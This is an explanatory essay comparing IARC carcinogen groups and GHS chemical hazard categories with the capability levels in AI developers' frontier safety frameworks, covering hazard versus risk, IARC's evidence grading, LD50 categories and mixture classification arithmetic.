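# Chemical hazard classes as models for AI capability levels

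## Hazard, risk and the two things a class can measure

Hazard classification sorts dangerous things into a few named classes so that people can act without reading the underlying studies. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, sorts suspected causes of cancer into groups. The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) sorts chemicals by the ways they can burn, explode, poison or pollute. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have also begun sorting them into capability levels, with names such as High and Critical.

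Chemical hazard schemes are an obvious place to look for a model of AI capability levels, since they are old, international and much debated. How well they work as a model depends on what their classes measure, and an IARC group measures something different from a GHS category for poisons.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is the capacity of a thing to cause a given harm under some circumstances. Drain cleaner, for example, can burn skin, and that hazard is the same whether the bottle is in a locked cupboard or open on the kitchen floor next to a toddler. The difference is in exposure, which is how much of a hazard reaches whom, by what route and for how long. Risk is the probability and severity of harm, given people's actual exposure. It is close to nil for the locked bottle, small for a plumber in gloves and high for the toddler.

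Potency is how little of a substance it takes to produce an effect, so a cleaner that burns skin even when diluted is more potent than one that burns only at full strength. Strength of evidence is how well the available studies support the claim that a hazard exists, whatever the size of the hazard. Nobody disputes that drain cleaner burns, but arguments about a chemical that might cause a tumour thirty years after contact are mostly about how strong the evidence is.

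IARC makes the same distinction between hazard and risk for cancer, and calls it fundamental. In the preamble to the monographs in which it publishes its evaluations, IARC (2019) defines a cancer hazard as "an agent that is capable of causing cancer". A cancer risk is an estimate of how likely cancer is at some level of exposure to that agent. "Agent" covers chemicals, viruses, radiation and even occupations, such as working as a painter. Although the monographs identified hazards, their series title referred to the evaluation of "carcinogenic risk" from the 1970s until 2019, when IARC changed it to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards".

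The eighth edition of the GHS (United Nations, 2019) gives the relation as hazard × exposure = risk. Hazard has no general unit, so the formula can't be used for actual calculation, but it shows that bringing either factor close to zero also brings the risk close to zero. A substance's chemistry usually fixes its hazard, so most safety work aims to reduce exposure through gloves, ventilation and locks.

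The vocabulary carries over to AI fairly well. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use), borrows safety engineering's definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm". It observes that writers on the most advanced AI look for hazards mainly in what the models can do. For a model, the nearest counterpart of exposure is who can use it, with what tools and under what safeguards. A toxicologist, however, knows before the test begins that the harm in question is a burn or a tumour, but the paper finds it unclear which hazardous events an assessor of the most advanced AI should look for.

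### The three schemes

IARC was founded in 1965 and soon began receiving requests for lists of known and suspected carcinogens. In 1971 its governing council resolved that it should publish monographs on the subject. For each volume, IARC now convenes a working group of scientists chosen for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Over about eight days, they review the published studies and place each agent in one of four groups: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). A working group whose meeting ended in November 2025 put the weedkillers atrazine and alachlor in Group 2A and the fungicide vinclozolin in Group 2B (IARC, 2025). The main users of the monographs are governments and health agencies. IARC makes no recommendations about regulation and leaves the decision to each of them.

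The GHS was created to help trade as much as to improve safety. Before it existed, one country might classify a liquid as flammable while its neighbour did not, so an exporter had to print different labels for the same drum. The 1992 Earth Summit in Rio called for a single system, and a United Nations sub-committee adopted one in December 2002. The sub-committee had 36 member countries in 2025, according to its secretary, García Couto (2025), in *Introduction to the GHS Sub-Committee Work, Updates (in General) and Latest Updates*. It works on amendments in two-year cycles. Its members write classification criteria but do not classify individual chemicals. Producers can apply the criteria to their own products and put the results on labels and safety data sheets for workers, consumers, transport crews and emergency responders. A GHS hazard class names the kind of hazard, such as acute toxicity,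 and a category grades the hazard within that class.

Countries can choose whether to use the GHS and which parts of it to adopt. UNITAR's *Understanding the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2024), a guide from the UN's training institute, calls these parts "building blocks". A country that adopts a hazard class must include at least its most severe category and may not skip a category in the middle. Adoption is uneven. The United Nations' *Work of the Committee of Experts on the Transport of Dangerous Goods* (2025) records that the United States moved its workplace rules from the third edition of the GHS to the seventh in 2024, when the tenth was already out. UNITAR repeats an older UN finding that the system was not operating in more than 120 countries. Governments have since agreed on a target of putting it into practice everywhere by 2030.

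Each AI developer writes its own scheme of capability levels, usually in a document called a frontier safety framework, and grades its own models, with no equivalent of IARC or the sub-committee behind the scheme. The schemes are built on capability thresholds, which are described abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model has them. Typical thresholds concern help with making biological weapons or attacking computer networks. A capability level is the grade a developer gives a model by comparing it with these thresholds. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The frameworks are mostly voluntary, although the European Union and California have begun to write parts of them into law. The first user of a capability level is the developer itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility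 Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind specify what the developer must do as capability rises, but include little on who further down the line may obtain the capability.

### How sure, or how bad

Suppose dozens of large, careful studies agree that solvent A slightly raises the rate of one rare cancer in people who breathe it at work for decades. Dye B has been tested in only two small, flawed rat studies, but in both, nearly every animal given a trace of it developed tumours. Which substance belongs in the higher class?

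Which chemical belongs in the higher class depends on what the class measures. Solvent A ranks far above dye B on strength of evidence, but dye B ranks higher on degree of hazard (severity, potency or both) if the rat studies are right. Whoever designs a single scale of classes has to choose which of the two it ranks, because readers can't recover either from a scale that blends them.

IARC groups agents by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer. It explains that the words "probably" and "possibly" in its group names have no quantitative meaning, and that "probably" only marks stronger evidence than "possibly". Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1 because the evidence that they cause cancer in humans is convincing. Yet IARC stresses that risk assessments have found a much higher risk of cancer from long-term smoking than from long-term consumption of processed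 meat. Because the groups reflect evidence, new studies can move an agent to a different group even if the agent has not changed. IARC first evaluated the weedkiller atrazine in the 1990s, for example, and reassessed it in 2025 with new studies.

The GHS categories for acute toxicity rank substances by degree of hazard, which here means potency. Acute toxicity is serious harm, above all death, after a single or short exposure, and the usual measure is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. OSHA's *Health Hazard Criteria (Mandatory)*, the American version of the rules, puts a swallowed poison in Category 1 if that dose is 5 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, while Category 4 goes up to 2,000. The category shows roughly how little of the substance is lethal, but not how many good studies support the figure. Acute toxicity is a clear case of ranking by hazard, whereas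 the GHS categories for carcinogens depend much more on the evidence than on potency.

Developers describe their AI levels as degrees of hazard. OpenAI's framework, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes, sets its thresholds where a capability would bring "a meaningful increase in risk of severe harm". It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical ranks above High because a model at that level could do more harm, not because the testers are surer of their results.

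| Scheme | What the class expresses | What moves a thing to a higher class | What it ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IARC groups | How well studies support the claim that an agent can cause cancer in humans | Stronger evidence | Strength of evidence |
| GHS acute toxicity categories | How small a dose can kill | A lower lethal dose | Degree of hazard |
| AI capability levels | How much harm a model's abilities could make possible | A more dangerous ability | Degree of hazard, going by the wording |

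The lower two rows are alike only up to a point, because toxicologists can work in milligrams while AI developers mostly rely on descriptions. Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds found in aviation or nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives OpenAI's definition of severe harm only partial credit, on the grounds that "thousands" is too vague and that OpenAI does not explicitly tie its thresholds to the definition. Also, not all developers grade hazard. Cohere, a Canadian developer, grades risk, because its tiers cover the likelihood and severity of harm in context.

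A developer assigns an AI capability level from tests, which can leave doubt about what the model can do. A name like High doesn't indicate how much doubt remains. IARC groups, by contrast, classify agents only by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer.

How much doubt to tolerate depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. Philosophers of science discuss this as inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. When one of those errors would do far more harm than the other, that difference should affect how much evidence a classifier requires.

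### Why classify a hazard without its exposure

People mostly want to know their risk, which they can't learn from a class that leaves out exposure. Such a class can also group bacon with cigarettes, even though smoking is far more dangerous. Leaving out exposure therefore needs a defence, and the people who run the chemical schemes have a decent one.

IARC identifies cancer hazards even where the risk looks low in some settings, partly because in many populations nobody knows or has recorded the exposure levels. Exposure may also be widespread at low levels, and a risk too small for any one person to worry about can still cause many tumours across a hundred million people.

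The same chemical is also used in many different settings. A drum of solvent may pass from a factory to a lorry, a warehouse and someone's garage, and different people are exposed to it in different ways at each stage. The chemist who classifies it cannot know who will be exposed or how. There are also far too many chemicals for any authority to regulate each one separately, so the United Nations' approach is to tell users what the hazards are and let them choose protective measures that suit their setting. Britain's safety regulator, HSE, states in *What is classification?* that classification "is about identifying intrinsic hazards, not controlling risks". "Intrinsic" means belonging to the substance itself and not to the way people use it.

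Exposures also change. A new use for an old chemical makes every earlier estimate of its risk out of date, but its hazard class stays the same, so the next risk assessment can start from it. IARC describes the work in this order: identifying what can cause cancer, estimating how likely cancer is at given doses, and then setting workplace limits or advising the public.

Medicines are an exception because a doctor prescribes a known dose and a drug regulator has already judged the risk of that dose acceptable. The patient's leaflet therefore covers the risks of taking the drug as prescribed rather than its intrinsic hazards, as the United Nations explains. Workers who make the drug may still need hazard information. There is much less reason to ignore exposure when somebody knows and controls it.

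By that reasoning, AI is hard to place. A company that runs a model on its own servers knows a good deal about exposure, since it decides who gets an account, which tools the model can use and what the filters block. In this respect it is more like the doctor than the solvent maker. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) accordingly argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and account for the conditions under which a developer releases the model. But developers also use the level to decide which safeguards a model needs, so it would be circular for the level to assume those safeguards. Exposure can also change suddenly if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them.

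*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that industry thresholds often leave it unclear whether the developer is assessing a model's raw capability or the capability together with its circumstances. For example, a threshold for automating attacks on well-defended computer systems is hard to interpret if it doesn't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. A lethal dose would be just as hard to interpret if the route of exposure were unknown, and the GHS criteria for acute toxicity give separate figures for swallowing a poison, breathing it and getting it on the skin.

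## How IARC turns evidence into a group

An IARC working group grades the evidence from human studies, animal studies and research on mechanisms separately, then combines the three grades under rules in the preamble to assign a group. The current rules date from 2019.

### Choosing the agents and the experts

About every five years, an advisory group recommends agents for review. Scientists and government agencies nominate candidates, and since 2003 the public has been able to as well. The advisory group that met in March 2024 considered more than 200 candidates. IARC chooses agents for each volume from those recommended, based on public health priorities and whether there are enough studies. It can also add an agent at short notice if a new hazard emerges. An agent qualifies only if people may be exposed to it and there is evidence to assess. The classified agents are therefore not a random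 sample of chemicals, and the list can't be used to estimate how common carcinogens are.

IARC announces the agents and calls for experts about a year before the meeting. For its October 2027 meeting on lead and cadmium, IARC set 25 September 2026 as the deadline for experts to apply. Everyone who might attend, including IARC's own staff, must declare financial interests, jobs, consulting, paid court testimony, research funding and public statements on the subject. About two months before the meeting, IARC publishes the names with a summary of these interests, so that outsiders can point out anything missing.

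An expert with a conflict of interest may attend as an "invited specialist" if the group needs their knowledge. Invited specialists can join the discussion and help write about exposure, but they can't write about the cancer studies or take part in the evaluation. Observers may speak only when the chair allows it.

Working group members have generally published research on the agents or on cancer, so the evidence will include some of their own papers. IARC has people unconnected with each study write or check its summary and lead the discussion of it. Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019), who worked on the revised preamble, defend the use of such specialists in their commentary *The IARC Monographs*. They argue that the vast majority judge the evidence fairly, but they rely on the programme's own experience and give no figures.

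The group reads only studies that are publicly available in final form or that a journal has accepted. For products such as pesticides and medicines, IARC gives regulators and companies a chance to make unpublished studies public, with enough detail for the group to check the methods and look for selective reporting. This rule became important in the dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate.

### Eight days in Lyon

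Members arrive with written drafts and form four subgroups, on exposure, cancer in humans, cancer in animals and mechanisms. The human, animal and mechanism subgroups each propose a grade for their evidence. The full working group then debates and adopts the grades, and the chair proposes an overall group.

The exposure subgroup describes who is exposed to the agent and at what levels. It also checks how well the main studies measured exposure, because poor measurement can lead a study to miss a real effect or find a false one. But it does not propose a grade, because the groups do not take exposure into account.

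IARC wants the working group to reach consensus, meaning broad agreement but not necessarily unanimity. The chair may poll the members when they seem divided. If they still differ substantially, the monograph may summarise the alternative interpretations and how much support each had. IARC doesn't release the working drafts, so outsiders can't see how members' opinions changed during the week.

IARC publishes a summary within weeks and the full monograph much later. The working group on cannabis smoking met from 3 to 10 November 2026, and IARC announced the result on 4 December. The 20 experts put cannabis smoking in Group 2A, according to *Cannabis smoking probably causes cancer, WHO research agency says* (Reuters, 2026). The full review should follow in 12 to 16 months, although the preamble sets a target of about nine.

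### Grading the three streams of evidence

Suppose roofers who use a certain sealant get more lung cancer than other workers. The sealant may be the cause, but the difference could also be due to chance if there are only a few cases, or to bias if doctors screened the roofers more carefully. If roofers smoke more than other people, it could be due to confounding, in which something else associated with the exposure causes the cancer.

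Evidence of cancer in humans is *sufficient* when studies link the agent to cancer and the working group can rule out chance, bias and confounding with reasonable confidence. It is *limited* when the agent is a credible cause but the working group can't rule out chance, bias or confounding with that confidence. It is *inadequate* when the studies are too poor, inconsistent or imprecise to support a conclusion either way, or when there are no studies in humans.

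IARC also has a grade for evidence suggesting that an agent does not cause cancer. It requires several high-quality studies that agree, cover the full range of human exposure and are precise enough to make more than a small effect unlikely. IARC adds that even such studies cannot exclude a very small risk.

Animal evidence is usually sufficient if the agent increases malignant tumours in two species, in two independent studies of one species, or in both sexes of one species in a single well-run study. It is limited if, for example, the agent increases only benign tumours, or if doubts remain about the studies' design or conduct. It is inadequate if major flaws prevent any conclusion or if there are no studies. The invented dye B, which gave tumours to nearly every rat in two small, flawed studies, would probably have only limited evidence. Solvent A's small but well-documented effect on workers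 would count as sufficient evidence in humans and put the solvent in Group 1.

Mechanistic evidence concerns what an agent does inside the body that could lead to cancer. It matters because long-term studies of people or rodents exist for only a fraction of the agents that people encounter. IARC organises this evidence around ten "key characteristics of carcinogens", properties that established human carcinogens often share. Researchers drew up the list by reviewing the agents already in Group 1. The characteristics include damaging DNA (as ethylene oxide does), making cells immortal (as some viruses do), suppressing the immune system (as certain drugs do), causing chronic inflammation and interfering with DNA repair.

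A working group can find that an agent has key characteristics without tracing every step from exposure to tumour. This makes the approach flexible, but having a key characteristic doesn't prove that an agent causes cancer. Oxidative stress, a kind of chemical damage to cells, is on the list even though harmless agents can cause it too, and IARC advises caution when it appears alone.

Mechanistic evidence is *strong* when results from several experimental systems agree and the overall body of work is coherent. It is *limited* when the studies are too narrow or have unexplained inconsistencies, and *inadequate* when there are few data, serious doubts about the studies, or only negative results. "Strong" describes the evidence, not the chemical's potency, so a weak carcinogen can have strong mechanistic evidence if researchers understand it well.

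When evidence of key characteristics is strong, the working group also records whether it comes from exposed people, human cells or tissues, or experimental systems such as rodents. The source can determine the agent's overall group.

### Combining the grades

The rules for combining the grades fit in a small table. The counts come from IARC's online database as it stood after the June 2026 meeting.

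| Group | Evidence it usually requires | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1, carcinogenic to humans | Sufficient evidence in humans; or sufficient evidence in animals plus strong mechanistic evidence in exposed humans | 135 |
| 2A, probably carcinogenic | At least two of: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, strong mechanistic evidence. At least one must involve humans or human cells | 98 |
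| 2B, possibly carcinogenic | Only one of the findings listed for 2A; or two, if neither involves humans or human cells | 329 |
| 3, not classifiable | Anything else | 498 |

Sufficient evidence in humans puts an agent in Group 1, regardless of what animal and mechanistic studies show. An agent can also enter Group 1 without a convincing study of cancer in people, but this requires strong evidence that it shows key characteristics of carcinogens in exposed people. IARC has added 24 agents to Group 1 since it re-evaluated the whole group in 2008–2009. It reports that key evidence for most of them came from studies of people exposed at work or in the environment.

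Two industrial chemicals that one working group assessed in March 2026 show why 2A requires evidence from humans or human cells. Tris(chloropropyl) phosphate and butyraldehyde both had sufficient evidence of cancer in animals and strong mechanistic evidence. For the phosphate, the mechanistic evidence came from human primary cells (cells taken directly from people), and the working group chose 2A. For butyraldehyde it came only from experimental systems, and IARC records that the chemical qualified for 2B "in two ways". The distinction is reasonable because rats and mice sometimes develop tumours through a mechanism that people don't have. Evidence from human cells reduces the doubt about whether a mechanism applies to people, which more evidence from rodents may not remove.

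A finding in human cells isn't enough for 2A by itself, however. The same working group put a third chemical, cumyl hydroperoxide, in 2B on strong mechanistic evidence alone, some of it from human primary cells. Cannabis smoking reached 2A on limited evidence of testicular cancer in people and strong evidence that the smoke can trigger biological changes associated with cancer.

IARC can also place an agent in Group 2A when there is strong evidence that it acts like the members of a known class of agents, at least one of which is already in Group 1 or 2A.

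Group 3 contains all remaining agents, including many with too little evidence to judge. It also includes some agents that clearly cause tumours in animals, if there is strong evidence that the mechanism doesn't operate in humans and no other evidence supports a higher group. IARC warns that being in Group 3 does not mean an agent is safe.

### One agent, four groups

Imagine a wood preservative called varnol. A daily dose of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight causes tumours in half of all rats, and this was true before anyone tested it. The table follows varnol as researchers learn more, changing one stream of evidence at a time.

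| What researchers have just learned | Humans | Animals | Mechanisms | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Inadequate | Inadequate | Inadequate | 3 |
| Varnol causes malignant tumours in rats and mice | Inadequate | Sufficient | Inadequate | 2B |
| It damages DNA in several experimental systems | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong (experimental systems) | 2B |
| It also damages DNA in human cells | Inadequate | Sufficient | Strong (human cells) | 2A |
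| Workers who use it get more bladder cancer, but smoking might explain this | Limited | Sufficient | Strong (human cells) | 2A |
| Larger studies rule out smoking and other explanations | Sufficient | Sufficient | Strong (human cells) | 1 |

Varnol moves through all four groups while its potency stays at 40 milligrams. Two of the new pieces of evidence don't change its group. The experimental work on DNA adds a second finding, but not one from humans or human cells. The first study of workers adds a third finding when two were already enough for 2A.

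The order of discovery also matters. If researchers had found strong evidence of DNA damage in the blood of exposed workers, varnol could have gone straight from Group 2B to Group 1 without any convincing study of cancer in people. Further research could also have lowered its group. If researchers had shown, after the first animal studies, that all the tumours came from a mechanism that doesn't operate in humans, varnol would have gone back to Group 3.

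A preservative a thousand times more potent would move through the same groups if its studies were given the same grades. Nobody could therefore work out the dose from the group, although potency does have some effect on the evidence. A more potent agent causes more tumours in a study of a given size, which makes chance easier to rule out.

### Judgement in the grades and the groups

The terms "probably" (2A) and "possibly" (2B) have no numerical meaning, so 2A doesn't mean that an agent is more likely than not to cause cancer. The strength of the evidence also varies within a group. In June 2026 a working group put three phthalates, chemicals that make plastics flexible, in 2B. IARC reports strong mechanistic evidence for all three. Two also had sufficient evidence of cancer in animals, but the third, dibutyl phthalate, had only limited animal evidence. The group name doesn't show this difference,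 but IARC publishes the grade for each type of evidence.

The table of combinations isn't binding either. IARC allows a working group to depart from it "exceptionally" if the framework misses something relevant and the group gives a clear rationale. Without this clause, a working group that knew the table gave the wrong classification would have to accept it or adjust one of the grades to get around it. Adjusting a grade would be worse, because it would misreport the evidence.

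Combining the three grades is almost mechanical, but assigning them takes much more judgement. For example, a working group must decide whether it can rule out confounding with "reasonable confidence". The experts who advised on the 2019 revision recommended against compulsory checklists or scoring systems. Samet and colleagues explain that the experts preferred procedures suited to the type of evidence, with the working group setting out its reasons. Two careful working groups could therefore read the same studies, grade one stream of evidence differently and reach different classifications, even though both followed the table exactly.

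### The 2019 revision

Before the 2019 revision, a working group usually evaluated the human and animal evidence first and then considered mechanistic evidence, sometimes using it to move an agent to a higher or lower group. Since then, it has considered all three together. The Monographs' title changed from "risks" to "hazards" at the same time, a change Samet and colleagues call semantic.

IARC also merged Group 4, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", into Group 3. This made little difference to the lists, as an archived IARC count covering the first 117 volumes shows one agent in Group 4 and 505 in Group 3. IARC reviews only agents that are already under some suspicion, so few were ever likely to qualify for Group 4. Samet and colleagues add that a definitive finding of no hazard from human studies would require adequate data on every susceptible population, circumstance of exposure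 and kind of cancer, which is nearly impossible.

A working group can still add a sentence to a Group 3 evaluation when the evidence suggests that the agent does not cause cancer. In their commentary, Samet and colleagues give the wording as "probably not carcinogenic to humans", but the preamble uses the more cautious "well-studied and without evidence of carcinogenic activity".

The advisers also considered merging 2A and 2B because some of the people and organisations IARC consulted thought the two groups were hard to tell apart. They kept them separate because they judged the strength of evidence to be distinctly different, and they tried to make the boundary clearer.

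IARC describes the 2019 preamble as current in the July 2026 version of its database and applies it to every volume from 124 onwards. IARC's *Standard Operating Procedure (SOP)* (2026), a document for its governing council, describes the division of labour with the World Health Organization (WHO), in which IARC identifies hazards and WHO headquarters carries out the full analysis of risk in specific exposure scenarios.

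The database held 1,060 classified agents after the June meeting, nearly half of them in Group 3 and about one in eight in Group 1. Cannabis smoking should raise the 2A count from 98 to 99. These totals include evaluations made under different rules, because the revision left old classifications in effect until a working group reviews the agent again. Under the previous preamble, from 2006, limited evidence in humans could be enough by itself to put an agent in 2A. Agents classified that way are still in 2A, although the same evidence would now normally put a new agent in 2B.

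## How the GHS grades chemicals

An IARC group always indicates the strength of the evidence, but each GHS hazard class has its own criteria, so categories in different classes can measure different things. A supplier grades a poison by how small a dose is lethal and a carcinogen by how strong the evidence is, then reports both hazards on one label using the same pair of signal words. The United Nations' *Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS)* (2023), the tenth edition, contains both sets of criteria.

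### Grading poisons by dose

The LD50 is the dose that kills half of a group of test animals. Half is a practical point to measure because one unusually tough or frail rat can shift the dose that kills the last animal or the first, but hardly affects the dose that kills half.

| Category | Oral LD50 (mg/kg) | Pictogram | Signal word | Hazard statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 or less | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
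| 2 | Over 5, up to 50 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | Over 50, up to 300 | Skull and crossbones | Danger | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | Over 300, up to 2,000 | Exclamation mark | Warning | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | None | Warning | May be harmful if swallowed |

Suppose a single dose of 250 mg/kg of varnol, the invented wood preservative, kills half the rats that swallow it. That makes varnol a Category 3 poison. If people were exactly as sensitive as rats, the same dose for a 70-kilogram person would be 17.5 grams, a little over a tablespoon. The upper limit of Category 1 would be 350 milligrams for that person, roughly the weight of an aspirin tablet.

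The boundaries between categories are conventions. A dose of 300 mg/kg, for example, doesn't mark any particular biological change in a rat. The United Nations settled on five categories to accommodate the systems that countries and industries already had. The transport sector, for instance, is the main user of the Category 1 cut-offs, which it uses to decide how securely to pack dangerous goods.

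Category 5 covers weak poisons that might still endanger vulnerable people. The United Nations discourages animal tests in this range unless the results are very likely to matter for human health, so a supplier can also assign the category without a measured LD50. Reliable reports of significant poisoning in people can be enough, as can any deaths among animals given Category 4 doses. European Union rules and American workplace rules omit Category 5.

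For inhaled poisons the measure is the LC50, the concentration in air that kills half the animals over four hours. Tests of other lengths need converting, and the United Nations works through two examples. In the first, the vapour of a liquid kills half the animals at 13.6 milligrams per litre over six hours. For vapours, the classifier squares the concentration (unless there is evidence for a different exponent), multiplies by the hours, divides by four and takes the square root:

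√(13.6² × 6 ÷ 4) = 16.7 mg/l

The liquid falls in Category 4, which for vapours runs from 10 to 20 mg/l. The second substance is a solid whose dust kills half the animals exposed to 0.26 mg/l for two hours. For dusts, the classifier multiplies the concentration by the exposure time and divides by four hours, which gives 0.26 × 2 ÷ 4 = 0.13 mg/l. The solid is therefore in Category 2, which for dusts runs from 0.05 to 0.5 mg/l. A vapour with the same figure would be in Category 1, because the cut-offs depend on the physical form as well as the route.

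The classifier needs some judgement to decide which number to use. If a chemical has been through valid tests in several species, the classifier has to choose the most appropriate LD50, and any human data count too. The category then follows from the table.

### Grading carcinogens by evidence

The GHS grades carcinogens by the strength of the evidence, not by a table of doses. Category 1A is for substances known to cause cancer in humans, largely from human evidence. Category 1B is for substances presumed to cause cancer in humans, largely from animal evidence. Category 2 is for suspected carcinogens, where the evidence isn't convincing enough for Category 1.

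The GHS borrows the words "sufficient" and "limited" from IARC but combines the grades differently. When researchers had shown only that varnol causes malignant tumours in rats and mice, IARC's rules put it in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". Under the GHS, positive results in two species point provisionally to Category 1B, "presumed" carcinogen, until someone has fully assessed whether the tumours are relevant to people. Once larger studies of workers had ruled out smoking and other explanations, varnol would move up to 1A.

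Limited human evidence together with limited animal evidence can also justify 1B, case by case. Either one alone usually leads to Category 2.

Classifiers are then more concerned if tumours appear at several sites, in both sexes or after an unusually short time. Tumours that appear only at doses high enough to make the animals severely ill are doubtful evidence about people. The United Nations generally asks for more complete information to lower the level of concern than to raise it, and a classifier may discount a tumour because of its mechanism only if there is conclusive evidence that the mechanism does not operate in humans. There is international agreement on very few such cases. One is a kind of kidney tumour in male rats that involves a protein called α2u-globulin.

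A substance can be classified as a cancer hazard without a cancer study of its own if it closely resembles a known carcinogen and other evidence gives substantial support. The United Nations gives the example of dyes related to benzidine, because the body can turn different dyes in this family into the same harmful products.

### What the label shows

The category determines the pictogram, the signal word and the hazard statement. All carcinogen categories have the same pictogram, the silhouette of a person with a starburst on the chest. Categories 1A and 1B use the signal word "Danger" and the statement "May cause cancer", while Category 2 uses "Warning" and "Suspected of causing cancer".

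So the label drops the main difference between Categories 1A and 1B, which is whether a substance is a known or a presumed carcinogen. The signal words also have two meanings. "Warning" instead of "Danger" means that the lethal dose is higher if the substance is a poison, but that the evidence is weaker if it is a carcinogen. A carcinogen labeled "Warning" may still turn out to be extremely potent.

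The word "may" is also awkward, because it doesn't reliably signal uncertainty. "May be harmful if swallowed" marks the weakest poisons, including some whose lethal dose toxicologists have measured well, and "May cause cancer" marks the carcinogens with the best evidence. "Suspected of causing cancer" is clearer, because readers can at least see that there is some doubt.

Once the human evidence was available, a bottle of pure varnol would show the skull and crossbones and the silhouette, with the statements "Toxic if swallowed" and "May cause cancer". The word "Danger" would appear once, covering both hazards. The label would be the same if varnol were a thousand times more potent as a carcinogen but no more poisonous.

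### Diluting a poison and diluting a carcinogen

Most products are mixtures, and here the two ways of grading lead to quite different arithmetic. For acute toxicity, a classifier uses test data on the whole mixture if there are any, then data on similar mixtures. Failing those, there is a formula, in which C is the percentage of each ingredient and ATE (acute toxicity estimate) is its LD50 or the nearest available substitute:

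100 ÷ ATE of the mixture = sum of (C ÷ ATE) over the ingredients

A cleaning fluid might contain 10% of an ingredient with an LD50 of 40 mg/kg, 20% of another with an LD50 of 500 mg/kg, and 70% water, which the classifier ignores. The sum is 10/40 + 20/500 = 0.29. The mixture's estimate is therefore 100 ÷ 0.29, or about 345 mg/kg, which puts it in Category 4.

Now suppose an ingredient that nobody has tested replaces some of the water and makes up 30% of the fluid. When more than 10% of a mixture is of unknown toxicity, the classifier subtracts the unknown percentage from the 100 in the numerator. The estimate becomes 70 ÷ 0.29, or about 241 mg/kg, and the fluid moves to Category 3, which carries a skull and crossbones. In effect, the correction assumes that the untested ingredient is as toxic as the rest of the fluid is on average. Without the correction, the ingredient would be treated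 like water. The supplier must also state, on the label, the safety data sheet or both, what percentage of the mixture has unknown acute toxicity.

If an ingredient has a category but no exact LD50, the classifier uses a standard value from the dangerous end of the category's range. A Category 3 poison counts as 100 mg/kg, though its true LD50 could be as high as 300. A supplier who knows the exact LD50 may therefore put the same mixture in a milder category than one who knows only the ingredient's category.

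The GHS usually classifies mixtures containing carcinogens by a concentration cut-off. A mixture with at least 0.1% of a Category 1 carcinogen is classified as a Category 1 carcinogen, and below 0.1% the ingredient normally doesn't affect the classification. Test data on the whole mixture can change this, but only if they are conclusive.

If a wood stain contains 2% varnol and everything else in it is harmless, its acute toxicity estimate is 100 ÷ (2/250) = 12,500 mg/kg. This is well above the upper limit of Category 5, so the label doesn't carry the skull and crossbones used for pure varnol. It still carries the same "May cause cancer" warning, which would apply unless the maker reduced varnol below 0.1%.

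Category 2 ingredients have two cut-offs. At 1% or more, regulators generally expect both a safety data sheet and a label. Between 0.1% and 1%, they all require the information on the data sheet, but each decides whether to require a warning on the label. The United Nations calls this a compromise between existing national practices.

### Who chooses the category

The supplier usually classifies the chemical, and in most cases it needs no authority's approval before it prints the label. This is similar to an AI developer grading its own model, except that governments wrote the criteria for chemicals. The European Union also adopts harmonised classifications, which are binding on every supplier, for some substances, mainly carcinogens and others with especially serious effects.

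Where no binding classification exists, two honest suppliers can classify the same chemical differently. For example, a chemical might have an LD50 of 340 mg/kg in rats and 280 mg/kg in mice. One supplier uses the rat figure, since the rat is the preferred species, and puts the chemical in Category 4, which is labelled with an exclamation mark. The other has reason to think that mice process the chemical more as people do, so it uses the mouse figure and puts the chemical in Category 3, which is labelled with a skull and crossbones.

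Other hazards leave more room for disagreement. In its guidance on skin allergies, the United Nations says there are no generally recognised rules for weighing several conflicting results. A classifier might adopt the strictest result from any study of adequate quality, or average the results. Both approaches are reasonable, but they can put the same chemical in different categories.

A shared list of classified chemicals would remove many of these differences. The sub-committee that maintains the GHS put the idea on its 2025–2026 programme, but only to assess it, according to García Couto.

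### The case for grading carcinogens by potency

A group of toxicologists has argued for years that grading carcinogens by strength of evidence is a mistake. *The codification of hazard and its impact on the hazard versus risk* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels at which a scheme can simplify what toxicologists know about a chemical.

Level 1 classifies chemicals by whether they can cause the harm at all. Level 2 sorts them into bands, typically three to five, by severity, potency or both. The categories for acute toxicity and skin irritation are both level 2 schemes. For skin irritation, the dose is fixed and the band depends on the severity of the reaction. Level 3 puts each chemical on a continuous scale. A toxicologist finds the dose at which little or no harm occurs and typically divides it by a safety factor to get an exposure limit for that chemical.

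Doe and colleagues count both the GHS scheme for carcinogens and IARC's as level 1, although the three GHS categories and four IARC groups make them look like level 2. The categories only record how sure the classifiers are that a chemical causes cancer, so the schemes treat all carcinogens as equal. Doe and colleagues make the same criticism of the GHS classes for reproductive toxicity and for mutations in sperm and egg cells.

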